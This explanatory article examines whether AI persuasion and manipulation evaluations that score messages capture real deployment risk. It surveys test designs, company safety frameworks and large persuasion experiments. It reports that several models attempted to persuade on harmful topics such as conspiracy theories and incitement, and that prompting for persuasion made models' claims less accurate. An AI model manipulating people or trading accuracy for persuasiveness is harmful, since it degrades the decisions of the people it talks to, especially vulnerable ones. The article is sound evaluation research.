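# Why manipulation evaluations that score message quality can miss deployment risk

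## How language models are tested for persuasion and manipulation

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text and can write fluent replies to almost anything a person types, including arguments, compliments and pleas. The companies that make these models, along with academic and nonprofit researchers, therefore test how far a model can change what people believe or do, and how readily it will try. These tests are called persuasion evaluations, or manipulation evaluations when the worry is improper influence. Most of them produce a number for a piece of text or for a model. People disagree about how much anyone can infer from that number about harm in ordinary use, and the answer depends largely on what the testers measured and what they left out.

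### Persuasion and manipulation

The definitions come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. The paper uses persuasion to mean any influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through threats or incentives too strong to refuse, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. It includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which uses cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making.

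For testing purposes, persuasion can be defined as any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a vulnerability. A message bypasses reasoning when it slips past someone's judgement unnoticed, and weakens it when it stirs up a fear or desire that the person consciously feels but that overrides what they think best. Manipulation often involves lying, but it doesn't have to. A fundraiser can exploit a widower's grief without telling him anything false.

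The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They also say, in a note to one of their tables, that giving good reasons in a language or technical vocabulary the listener can't follow is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. If they're right, the same paragraph can be rational persuasion for one reader and manipulation for another, so nobody can classify it correctly from the text alone.

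The paper also distinguishes harm in the process of persuasion (damage to a person's autonomy) from harm in the outcome (lost money, an injury, an eating disorder). It concentrates on the process, partly because outcomes depend so much on the individual. Advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. This focus is sensible because it makes the problem tractable, and it suits testers who have only transcripts. But regulators and companies worry mostly about outcome harm, and the paper lists age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message among the things that make people easier or harder to persuade.

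A message score is a number given to a text or a model without regard to who received the text or when. It can come from a judge or from the average effect on a panel of readers. Deployment risk is the expected harm from a model in real use, including misuse.

### What the testers score

The simplest design comes from survey research. A reader rates their agreement with a claim, reads one written argument for it, and rates their agreement again. The text is fixed, and the reader cannot reply to it. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, ran a study of this kind in 2024, using the average change between the two ratings as the score. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) classes the study as unpersonalised because the people who supply the material are not the people who judge it. The paper treats this as a real drawback, since tailoring a message to its recipient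 may be part of what makes it persuasive.

An average also doesn't show which readers changed their answers. Suppose a hundred readers answer on a seven-point scale. The average shift is half a point if every reader shifts by half a point, but also if ten readers shift by five points and the other ninety don't change. A teacher comparing essays might consider the two results equally good, but the second is much worse if the concern is fraud or radicalisation.

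OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, which is also no longer used, ranks a model's arguments against human ones by how persuasive judges find them. It is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The test provides a human baseline, but the ranking shows only relative persuasiveness. A model that outranks most of the humans may be very persuasive, or most of the humans may have persuaded nobody. The judges also rate the arguments instead of reporting their own agreement before and after reading them, as Anthropic's readers did, so a model can rise in the ranking without changing anyone's mind.

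Simulated tests use no human participants. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one language model tries to talk another into donating money, and the testers record whether it succeeds. They can repeat the test as often as they like and set the target's character in advance, without harming anyone. The method assumes that a language model reacts to pressure roughly as a person would, an assumption that Kowal and colleagues describe as widely disputed. A simulated donor has no rent to pay or recent bereavement unless the tester writes these into the instructions, and even then its response is a model's guess at how such a person would behave.

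All of these tests measure whether persuasion succeeds. Kowal and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because an attempt that fails with one listener might succeed with another. Their benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, counts attempts instead. The researchers give the model under test a statement to promote. A second model plays a person who rejects the statement, with a starting belief drawn at random between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. The two exchange messages for a set number of rounds. After each round, a third model reads the whole conversation but labels only the persuader's latest message as an attempt or not, and a separate tool identifies refusals. The statements range from the trivial (cake is better than pie) through conspiracy theories to incitement of serious crime. The software can track how the simulated person's belief changes, but the researchers left that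 feature off for all the results they report.

These tests measure propensity, meaning how often a model attempts persuasion or manipulation under given instructions. In the 2025 results, leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did so almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. On plainly harmful topics, even the model with the lowest rate did so in about a quarter of cases.

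The follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), tested three models from late 2025. Compliance with requests to persuade on the plainly harmful topics had fallen to nearly zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

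The follow-up's standard instructions tell the model that it is taking part in research and should persuade as if its life depended on it. When the researchers cut those two sentences in a side experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on the harmful topics fell to 75%. In another, they varied how much the model reasoned before answering, and its rate fell from about 90% at the low setting to about 25% at the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings. So for some models the attempt rate depends on the instructions and settings as well as the model, and those used in the test may differ from those a scammer or an ordinary customer uses.

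Controlled experiments with people are the most demanding of these designs and the only one that can establish efficacy, meaning how much an attempt changes beliefs or actions compared with a control group. Google DeepMind's studies with more than 10,000 participants are the largest example here. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how the researchers randomly assigned people to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, a model given a persuasive goal but no such instructions, or a comparison group without AI. They measured attitudes before and after, then gave participants a task, such as making a simulated investment. This design records much more than a rating of a text, but the researchers still set the topic and occasion, and every participant has agreed to take part in a study. King cautions that behaviour in such a setting doesn't necessarily predict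 behaviour outside it.

### Expected harm as a sum

It helps to have one expression in which all these measurements can find a place. Take every person *i* whom a model might affect and every moment *t* at which it might affect them. Then

H = Σ R(i,t) × A(i,t) × Y(m,i,t) × L(i,t)

where H is the expected harm and the sum runs over all people and moments. R is the chance that the model's messages reach this person at this moment. A is the chance that the model, having reached them, attempts manipulation. Y is the chance that the person yields, given the message *m*, who they are and what moment it is. L is what they, or others, lose if they do.

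Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each is conditional on the ones before it. Adding the products is also valid, even when people influence one another, because the expected value of a total always equals the sum of the expected values. The expression fits some harms poorly. A few thousand changed votes may do no harm unless they tip an election, so there is no natural loss to assign to each voter. Losses can also depend on earlier ones, since someone who has already handed over their savings cannot lose them again. The expression works tolerably well for tallying losses that fall on individuals, such as those from fraud or self-harm.

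To get a message score, a tester shows message *m* to a panel at a time the tester chooses and averages the results. At best, this average estimates Y, the chance of yielding, averaged over the people on the panel at the time of the test. Even that is uncertain, because a half-point shift on a rating scale is not a probability that someone will act, and a judge's opinion of an argument is further still from one. The Attempt to Persuade Eval estimates A under one set of instructions. None of the designs estimates R or L.

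Perhaps this doesn't matter much. Why not estimate Y on a panel, estimate the other terms separately, and multiply the averages? The algebra shows when that works. Write *w* for the product R × A × L, the weight that each person and moment carries. If there are N combinations of person and moment, then

H = N × [ mean(w) × mean(Y) + cov(w, Y) ]

The last term is the covariance of weight and yielding. It is zero when the two are uncorrelated, and positive when the people who have the most to lose at the moment the model reaches them are also more likely to give in. A panel that resembles the public can estimate mean(Y), but its average doesn't include the covariance, however large the panel is.

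Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 20 would fall for a certain message with probability 0.9, and the other 980 with probability of about 0.002. The average is 2%, which is the score the message would get from a representative panel. Each victim loses $1,000. A fraudster who contacts 100 people at random can expect two victims and $2,000, while one whose 100 contacts include the 20 most susceptible people can expect about 18 victims and $18,000. The harm is nine times greater, even though the message, its score and the number of contacts are the same.

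These numbers were chosen for illustration, and real populations may be far less lopsided. If susceptibility varies little between people and from day to day, or if nobody can tell in advance who will be susceptible and when, the covariance will be small and the panel average will work quite well.

### Which release decisions rest on these tests

EU law now gives manipulation tests some official standing. The AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and, separately, places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives these providers a way to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. Under Measure 4.2 of the code, signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, are acceptable. The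 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) presents this measure alongside the companies' own policies. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists harmful manipulation in a template for company frameworks as one of four primary risk categories, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The companies have handled this differently. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, July) ties safeguards to thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but has no threshold for persuasion. It mentions manipulation mainly as a tendency that developers should show their models lack, as part of the case that the models won't commit sabotage. The policy leaves legal duties to other documents, and Anthropic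 (2026) states that it assesses harmful manipulation under one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025.

OpenAI's main safety policy once treated persuasion as a risk to track before release. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not include persuasion among its three tracked categories. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a further revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the reasons it gave were cyberattack capabilities and alignment.

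Meanwhile, legal requirements have brought harmful manipulation back into consideration. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, lists it as one of four systemic risks. For the other three, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and defines capability tiers. It does neither for manipulation, and calls its approach there exploratory. OpenAI says many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are better handled by monitoring after release than by evaluating models beforehand.

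Monitoring models after release has some merit, because a campaign's reach and the losses it causes can only really be measured once people are using the model. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, so it offers little help to someone deciding whether to release a model.

Manipulation tests have the clearest power to delay a release at Google DeepMind. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines an exploratory critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if, over the course of interactions, it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it comes to a critical level. The company deems the risk acceptable if the model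 has not reached any critical level. Otherwise, it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and at this stage it considers the scope of the deployment, the likelihood of misuse and the record of past incidents.

Under the framework, assessors consider Y first and fully consider R only if Y is high enough. The framework lists the scope of deployment only at the later stage, and a moderately persuasive model with an enormous number of users might never get that far. An assessor could consider reach earlier, however, because the definition of the level mentions expected harm.

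It therefore matters a great deal how well the first stage measures efficacy. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues examined the data behind the second finding. The average odds that a participant would change their mind had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there were so few data points that the error bars spanned almost the whole chart. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model was more effective. That may be too strong, since intervals that wide are also compatible with no change. But they are compatible with much more than a doubling too, and a test with so little statistical power would probably have found no evidence of greater efficacy whether or not the model was more effective.

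## The case for scoring the message

A company deciding whether to release a model can retrain it, change its system prompt or hold it back, but it can't control whom a fraudster writes to or whether that person has just lost a spouse. The argument for scoring messages is that it tests what the developer controls, in a way that others can repeat on later models. Toxicologists do much the same when they measure how poisonous a substance is per gram without knowing who might swallow it.

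Scoring the message also has practical advantages. If researchers draw readers from one pool and assign them at random to different models, any difference in the averages beyond chance comes from the models. Such readers are also easy to find. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro had too few data points, and recruiting a few thousand more survey-takers to fix that is far easier than finding a few thousand people bereaved within the past month.

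Convenience would count for little if the score had nothing to do with harm. But the expression for expected harm gives a condition under which the two go together. The troublesome term was the covariance between weight and yielding, and a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

|cov(w, Y)| ≤ sd(w) × sd(Y)

If everyone were equally likely to yield, sd(Y) and the covariance would both be zero, no matter how unevenly the model's reach and people's losses were distributed.

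A weaker condition is enough for comparing two models. Suppose people differ enormously, but a new model is *k* times as likely as the old one to win over any given person at any given moment. If reach, attempts and losses stay the same, then

H(new) = Σ w × kY = k × H(old)

and the panel average changes by the same factor. In the town of 1,000, a message half as effective on everybody would score 1% instead of 2%, and the well-informed fraudster would take about $9,000 instead of $18,000. The score gets both totals wrong and the comparison right. For a company asking whether its new model is worse than the last one, that may be all it needs.

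*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models mostly kept their relative positions when the topic changed. It reports two experiments with 19,145 participants, on a $15 minimum wage and on cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support on the minimum wage by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. The order on immigration was the same, though those estimates were much less precise. The exceptions were that GPT-5 matched Claude when the models argued against policies that participants favoured, and that Grok 4 slightly outperformed GPT-4.1 on one issue in the earlier experiment. Two political questions are also a narrow basis for judging how stable the rankings are.

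### The levers of political persuasion

The largest experiments on the subject come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports on 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view. Most then talked with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and everyone rated the statements again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Across three studies, they used 19 models and 707 issues, and varied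 four factors that people had suspected of making AI persuasive.

The first was size. A tenfold increase in training computation came with 1.59 more points of persuasion, but among models that companies had refined by their own methods, computation had no reliable relationship with persuasion. Two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

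The two releases differed in their post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues did their own post-training. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference, but using a reward model worked much better. This second model had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and it picked the most promising of at least twelve candidates at each turn. It added 2.3 points to the effect of open Llama models. The smallest of these, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9 and matched the older GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already refined. The paper reports that the largest boost from post-training was 51%.

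Prompting also mattered. The researchers gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. When told simply to be as persuasive as possible, models moved opinion by 8.34 points. When told to focus on facts and evidence, they moved it by 10.60 points, 27% more. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which first draws out the listener's views at length.

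Personalisation had little effect, with an average gain of 0.43 points and no version gaining more than one point. One version gave the model the participant's initial rating and reasons. Other versions also used age, gender, education, party and similar details in the training data or the reward model.

This ranking is the best evidence for message scores. What a developer does to a model seems to matter several times more than the information the model has about its listener. But the personalisation result is narrower than it may appear, because even without a profile, a model in conversation could respond to whatever the participant typed. The experiment therefore measured what a profile adds to that. Tailoring a message is also different from selection, which the fraudster in the town relied on without changing a word of the message.

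The same experiments count against rating a single text, the simplest kind of score. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Someone who favours message scores can accept this and score whole conversations, though this takes more work.

### Information density and accuracy

The researchers think the facts-and-evidence prompt worked best because of information density, which they measured as the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract these claims from every message in about 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

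Prompts that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation across prompts was 0.76, with an uncertainty interval of 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers also predicted the average number of claims for every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation, and used that number to predict opinions. They compared this prediction with the best one they could make directly from the conditions. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in opinions that the conditions could explain, and for 75% among models that companies had post-trained.

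These percentages describe differences between experimental conditions, such as one prompt against another, not differences between people. The finding therefore explains a good deal about why some messages have a higher average effect than others, but nothing about how evenly that effect is spread across people.

Claims were less accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81% of claims met that threshold. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the facts-and-evidence prompt and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The 500 conversations predicted by a statistical model to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and nearly 30% of their claims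 were inaccurate.

Falsehoods don't necessarily persuade better. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the work, suggests that a model trying to include many facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to less reliable claims.

At least part of manipulation is visible in the text, which partly supports scoring the message. El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresenting information as one form of manipulation, and a fact-checker can find it in a transcript without knowing who received the message.

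### Models against expert humans

In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The models received the facts-and-evidence instructions from the earlier work.

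The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders and gave them financial incentives to do well. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 survey-takers to find the most persuasive. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The researchers paid £140 an hour for 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

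| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey-takers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. The comparable gap before coaching was 6.0 points. During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved someone, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

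The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Participants' ratings of the slowed AI dropped most for strength of argument and for how much they had learned, and about half as much for feeling understood. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in average effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted 75%.

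Cutting a message to a sixth of its length removes more than facts, so the experiment can't fully isolate their effect. But once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes information the best available explanation for the AI's lead in changing opinions.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something neutral, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. This result is separate from the AI's 5.9-point lead on opinions. The AI was instructed to explain what each donation achieves,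 but the experiment didn't include a slowed-down version of the AI, and participants rated the AI furthest ahead of the canvassers on helping them form a concrete plan to give. The experiment therefore shows that the AI's advantage can extend to behaviour, but not that information was the cause. Earlier petition experiments are a reason for caution about that explanation, because information-dense conversations did worse in them at getting people to act.

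Most of the effect on opinions had faded by a follow-up survey, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was undetectable. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

The study also compared the AI with humans in 49 overlapping subgroups, defined by demographics, politics and psychology. The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. This is good evidence that the better persuader is better with nearly everyone, but weaker evidence that it is better by the same factor. The lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable, though the second group had less room to move.

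### Facts, or the number of facts?

If information drives persuasion, taking it away should weaken the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* on people who believed a conspiracy theory. A model that argued with them using evidence lowered their belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. A model instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8 points. Changing other features, such as presenting the exchange as a debate, made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, a single message written for the individual had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

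One result seems to conflict with the claim that information density matters. When Costello and colleagues told the model to be brief, it used half as many words and a third fewer claims (about 18 instead of 26), yet belief fell by 13.8 points, if anything more than without the instruction. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Hackenburg and colleagues related persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each claim adds less than the one before. If going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 4.2 points, going from 26 to 18 should reduce it by about 1.5. This is a rough calculation across different topics, but an effect of that size is just within the range that Costello and colleagues' data allow, and their experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points.

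Chen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile, because they reused the facts-and-evidence prompt and found no overall gain. The prompt increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0. A tester who counted facts instead of using the panel would have wrongly concluded that the prompt made GPT-5 more persuasive. Counts also change from one generation of models to the next. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the 2025 experiments on 60 of the same positions and found 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier work, probably because the model was newer.

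The case for scoring messages can still hold. It depends on a message's content accounting for most of its effect on people, and Costello and colleagues' results fit that well. The number of claims in a message is probably not a reliable substitute for measuring that effect, but the case doesn't depend on it being one.

### Similar effects across groups

The remaining support comes from political science, and much of it predates chatbots. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), Yale political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that people on opposite sides of an issue respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount, so opponents who start far apart stay far apart. He draws on a long series of randomised experiments with articles, videos and research summaries. The typical effect is small, around five percentage points, and falls to between a third and a half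 of its original size after ten days.

One experiment used a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat income tax. In an online sample, the article moved Republicans by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.54. Among journalists, lawyers and others who work around policy in Washington, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29. Both parties moved towards the article's position, and Coppock calls the effects qualitatively similar. But the online Republicans moved about twice as far as the online Democrats, and the reported standard errors suggest this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

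A twofold difference in how people respond would distort an estimate of harm only modestly. Suppose half the population responds like those Republicans and half like those Democrats, so the panel average is about 0.84. A campaigner who reached only the more responsive half would get 1.13, or 35% more than the panel average. That error is tolerable, and much smaller than the factor of nine in the town. If people vary this way, message scores are a reasonable guide to harm.

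But Coppock's evidence concerns groups, and group averages can be parallel when individual responses are not. If the town's twenty susceptible people are split evenly between two political parties of equal size, both parties will show an average response of 2%, even though a few people account for nearly all the losses. Party, age and education are easy to record in a survey, but they may have little to do with who is ready to believe a stranger in a given week.

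Coppock says the strong form of the hypothesis, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is trivially easy to falsify. The weak form is only that information doesn't push some groups backwards. The case for message scores depends on a claim between the two. Coppock also excludes group cues, which are messages about which party or group supports what, from the hypothesis because they can push people in opposite directions.

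Other political scientists raised questions about these limits in a published discussion, *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). John Sides asked how many real political messages arrive without group cues, and whether the effects are still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Jamie Druckman asked how common general messages are now that campaigners target so many of their messages, and how uniform the effects would be if the important differences lay in context or dosage rather than the kind of person. Druckman's second question matters most here because a recently bereaved man is in a different context than he was a month ago but in the same demographic group.

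### What its defenders have to concede

Nearly all of this evidence is about opinions on public policy. The rest covers conspiracy beliefs and charitable giving, and no participant in these experiments stood to lose more than a £1 bonus that the researchers had just given them. An argument about the minimum wage may depend on facts in a way that a romance scammer's plea for money does not.

The participants had also volunteered for a study and were paid for their time. They had reason to read what the model wrote and no reason to think that replying could harm them. The evidence is mixed on whether people respond differently when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Costello and colleagues found no detectable difference when they told participants in advance, whereas *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosure reduced persuasion.

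In 2025, the researchers who ran the largest experiments doubted whether many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues added that people's exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so reach can matter more than skill for mass persuasion.

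## The case for measuring the recipient and the moment

The case against message scores starts from the claim that a message's effect depends on who receives it and when. The same words may do nothing to one person and ruin another, and might not have affected the second person a month earlier. Philosophers, psychologists, lawmakers and fraud researchers have each contributed part of the argument, though some parts are stronger than others.

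### Manipulation as a relation

The philosophical part of the case comes mainly from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019). *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by asking themselves what was affecting their choice. The vulnerabilities include biases that nearly everyone shares, such as the tendency to go along with the crowd, and a person's own fears, hopes and money troubles.

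Their best example is a doctor's advert. A banner with the doctor's contact details, shown to visitors to a health website, is unlikely to manipulate anyone. But suppose the doctor is a psychiatrist, and the banner appears only to people the advertiser suspects are depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst. Susser and colleagues would condemn this as manipulative. The psychiatrist could run the same banner harmlessly on the health website, so anyone scoring the wording would have to give both uses the same mark.

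If this account is right, you can't tell whether a message is manipulative just by studying it, because that also depends on who receives it and when.

A judge who reads a whole conversation can learn some of the recipient's circumstances from the transcript. If a widower mentions that his wife died in March, the judge can see whether the model exploits his grief. But a judge who checks for this has already begun to measure the recipient, and the method works only for vulnerabilities that come up in the conversation. A fraudster who finds lonely people on a dating site can write to them for weeks without mentioning loneliness. Some testers outside AI already look beyond the text. The NIST Phish Scale, for example, rates a phishing email partly by how well it fits the recipient's job.

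Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert or exploit a vulnerability. Robert Noggle surveys the debate in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). He groups Susser and colleagues with those who think manipulation bypasses reason, and he objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are rather hard to miss. The several rival accounts he covers differ in how much a scorer could judge from the text alone.

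The view that manipulation is trickery suits text-only scoring best. If trickery just means planting false beliefs, a scorer who can look up the facts will catch much of it. But most philosophers who hold this view think trickery covers more than false beliefs. Noggle's early version, from 1996, also counts attempts to produce emotions that don't suit the situation. On that version, a message that makes someone feel guilty is manipulative if they have nothing to feel guilty about, so the scorer would need to know what they had done. Claudia Mills adds that the manipulator knows the reasons on offer are bad, which is hard to establish about a language model.

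Another view treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The words carry some pressure, but most of their force comes from the doctor's standing with the patient. A stranger could say the same thing and have no effect. Joel Rudinow explicitly ties manipulation to the recipient, counting pressure as manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness in the target.

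Michael Klenk's account of manipulation doesn't depend on the recipient. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that they influence people without regard to whether their method reveals any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. A model whose replies were picked purely for predicted persuasiveness, like some of those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, looks like a fairly clear case, whatever any one reply contains. To find this kind of manipulation, a tester would examine how the developer trained and ran the model. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work, and instead lists features that make an influence more or less manipulative, including exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target. A judge could spot some of these in a transcript but would have to guess at the others.

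Text-only scoring works best if manipulation is defined as deception about checkable facts, and it gets steadily worse as the definition widens. Such deception matters a great deal, but the narrow definition leaves out a fundraiser who exploits a widower's grief without telling him anything false. Most people would want a manipulation test to catch that fundraiser.

None of this shows that message scores are bad at predicting harm. Suppose that depressed people responded to the psychiatrist's banner just as everyone else did, at every hour of the day. Targeting them would still be manipulative in intent, but a panel average would still predict the number of bookings well. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, by Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock, makes a similar point in reply to Susser and colleagues' claim that manipulation deprives people of autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated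 and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who thinks that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs to show it empirically. Anyone who thinks that a recipient's condition changes how much money they lose needs to show that empirically too.

### When arguments matter

The best-known psychological theory on this question is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the content of a message. When people are both able and motivated to think, they are persuaded mainly by argument quality, meaning how strong the reasons and evidence are on examination. When they are tired, distracted or uninterested, simpler cues matter more, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Most people are between these extremes most of the time.

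The classic experiment is by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They played 145 undergraduates a recorded case for making students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Students heard that their university might introduce the exam either the following year or in ten years, after they had left. Some heard strong arguments with statistics, and others heard weak ones that relied on anecdote and opinion. The researchers also attributed the case either to a local high school class or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education. Among students who might have to sit the exam, the quality of the arguments made a large difference and the source made little. The reverse was true among the other students.

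The best defence of message scores required a new model to be *k* times as persuasive as the old one with everybody. But the 1981 results suggest that a model giving excellent arguments in the voice of a teenager would do better with people who are thinking hard, while one giving poor arguments in the voice of a commission would do better with people who aren't. There is then no single *k*, and the score can get the comparison between models wrong as well as the total. Survey-takers paid to read and rate a message probably pay more attention to it than someone glancing at a phone in a supermarket queue.

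The theory also complicates the finding that fact-heavy messages persuade. In another exam experiment, published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo found that students with little at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than after three, even if the arguments were weak. Adding weak arguments did not increase agreement among students with more at stake. A long reply full of facts may therefore persuade careful readers by the quality of its facts and careless readers by their number. If so, two models could get the same average score for different reasons and perform very differently with a new audience.

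Of critics' many objections to the model, the most serious here concerns its definition of argument quality. Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by testing them on readers and keeping those that prompted mostly favourable thoughts in readers who considered them. This makes it much less surprising that strong arguments persuade people who think about them. "Argument quality" in these experiments is therefore also a kind of panel score, and may have little to do with logic or truth.

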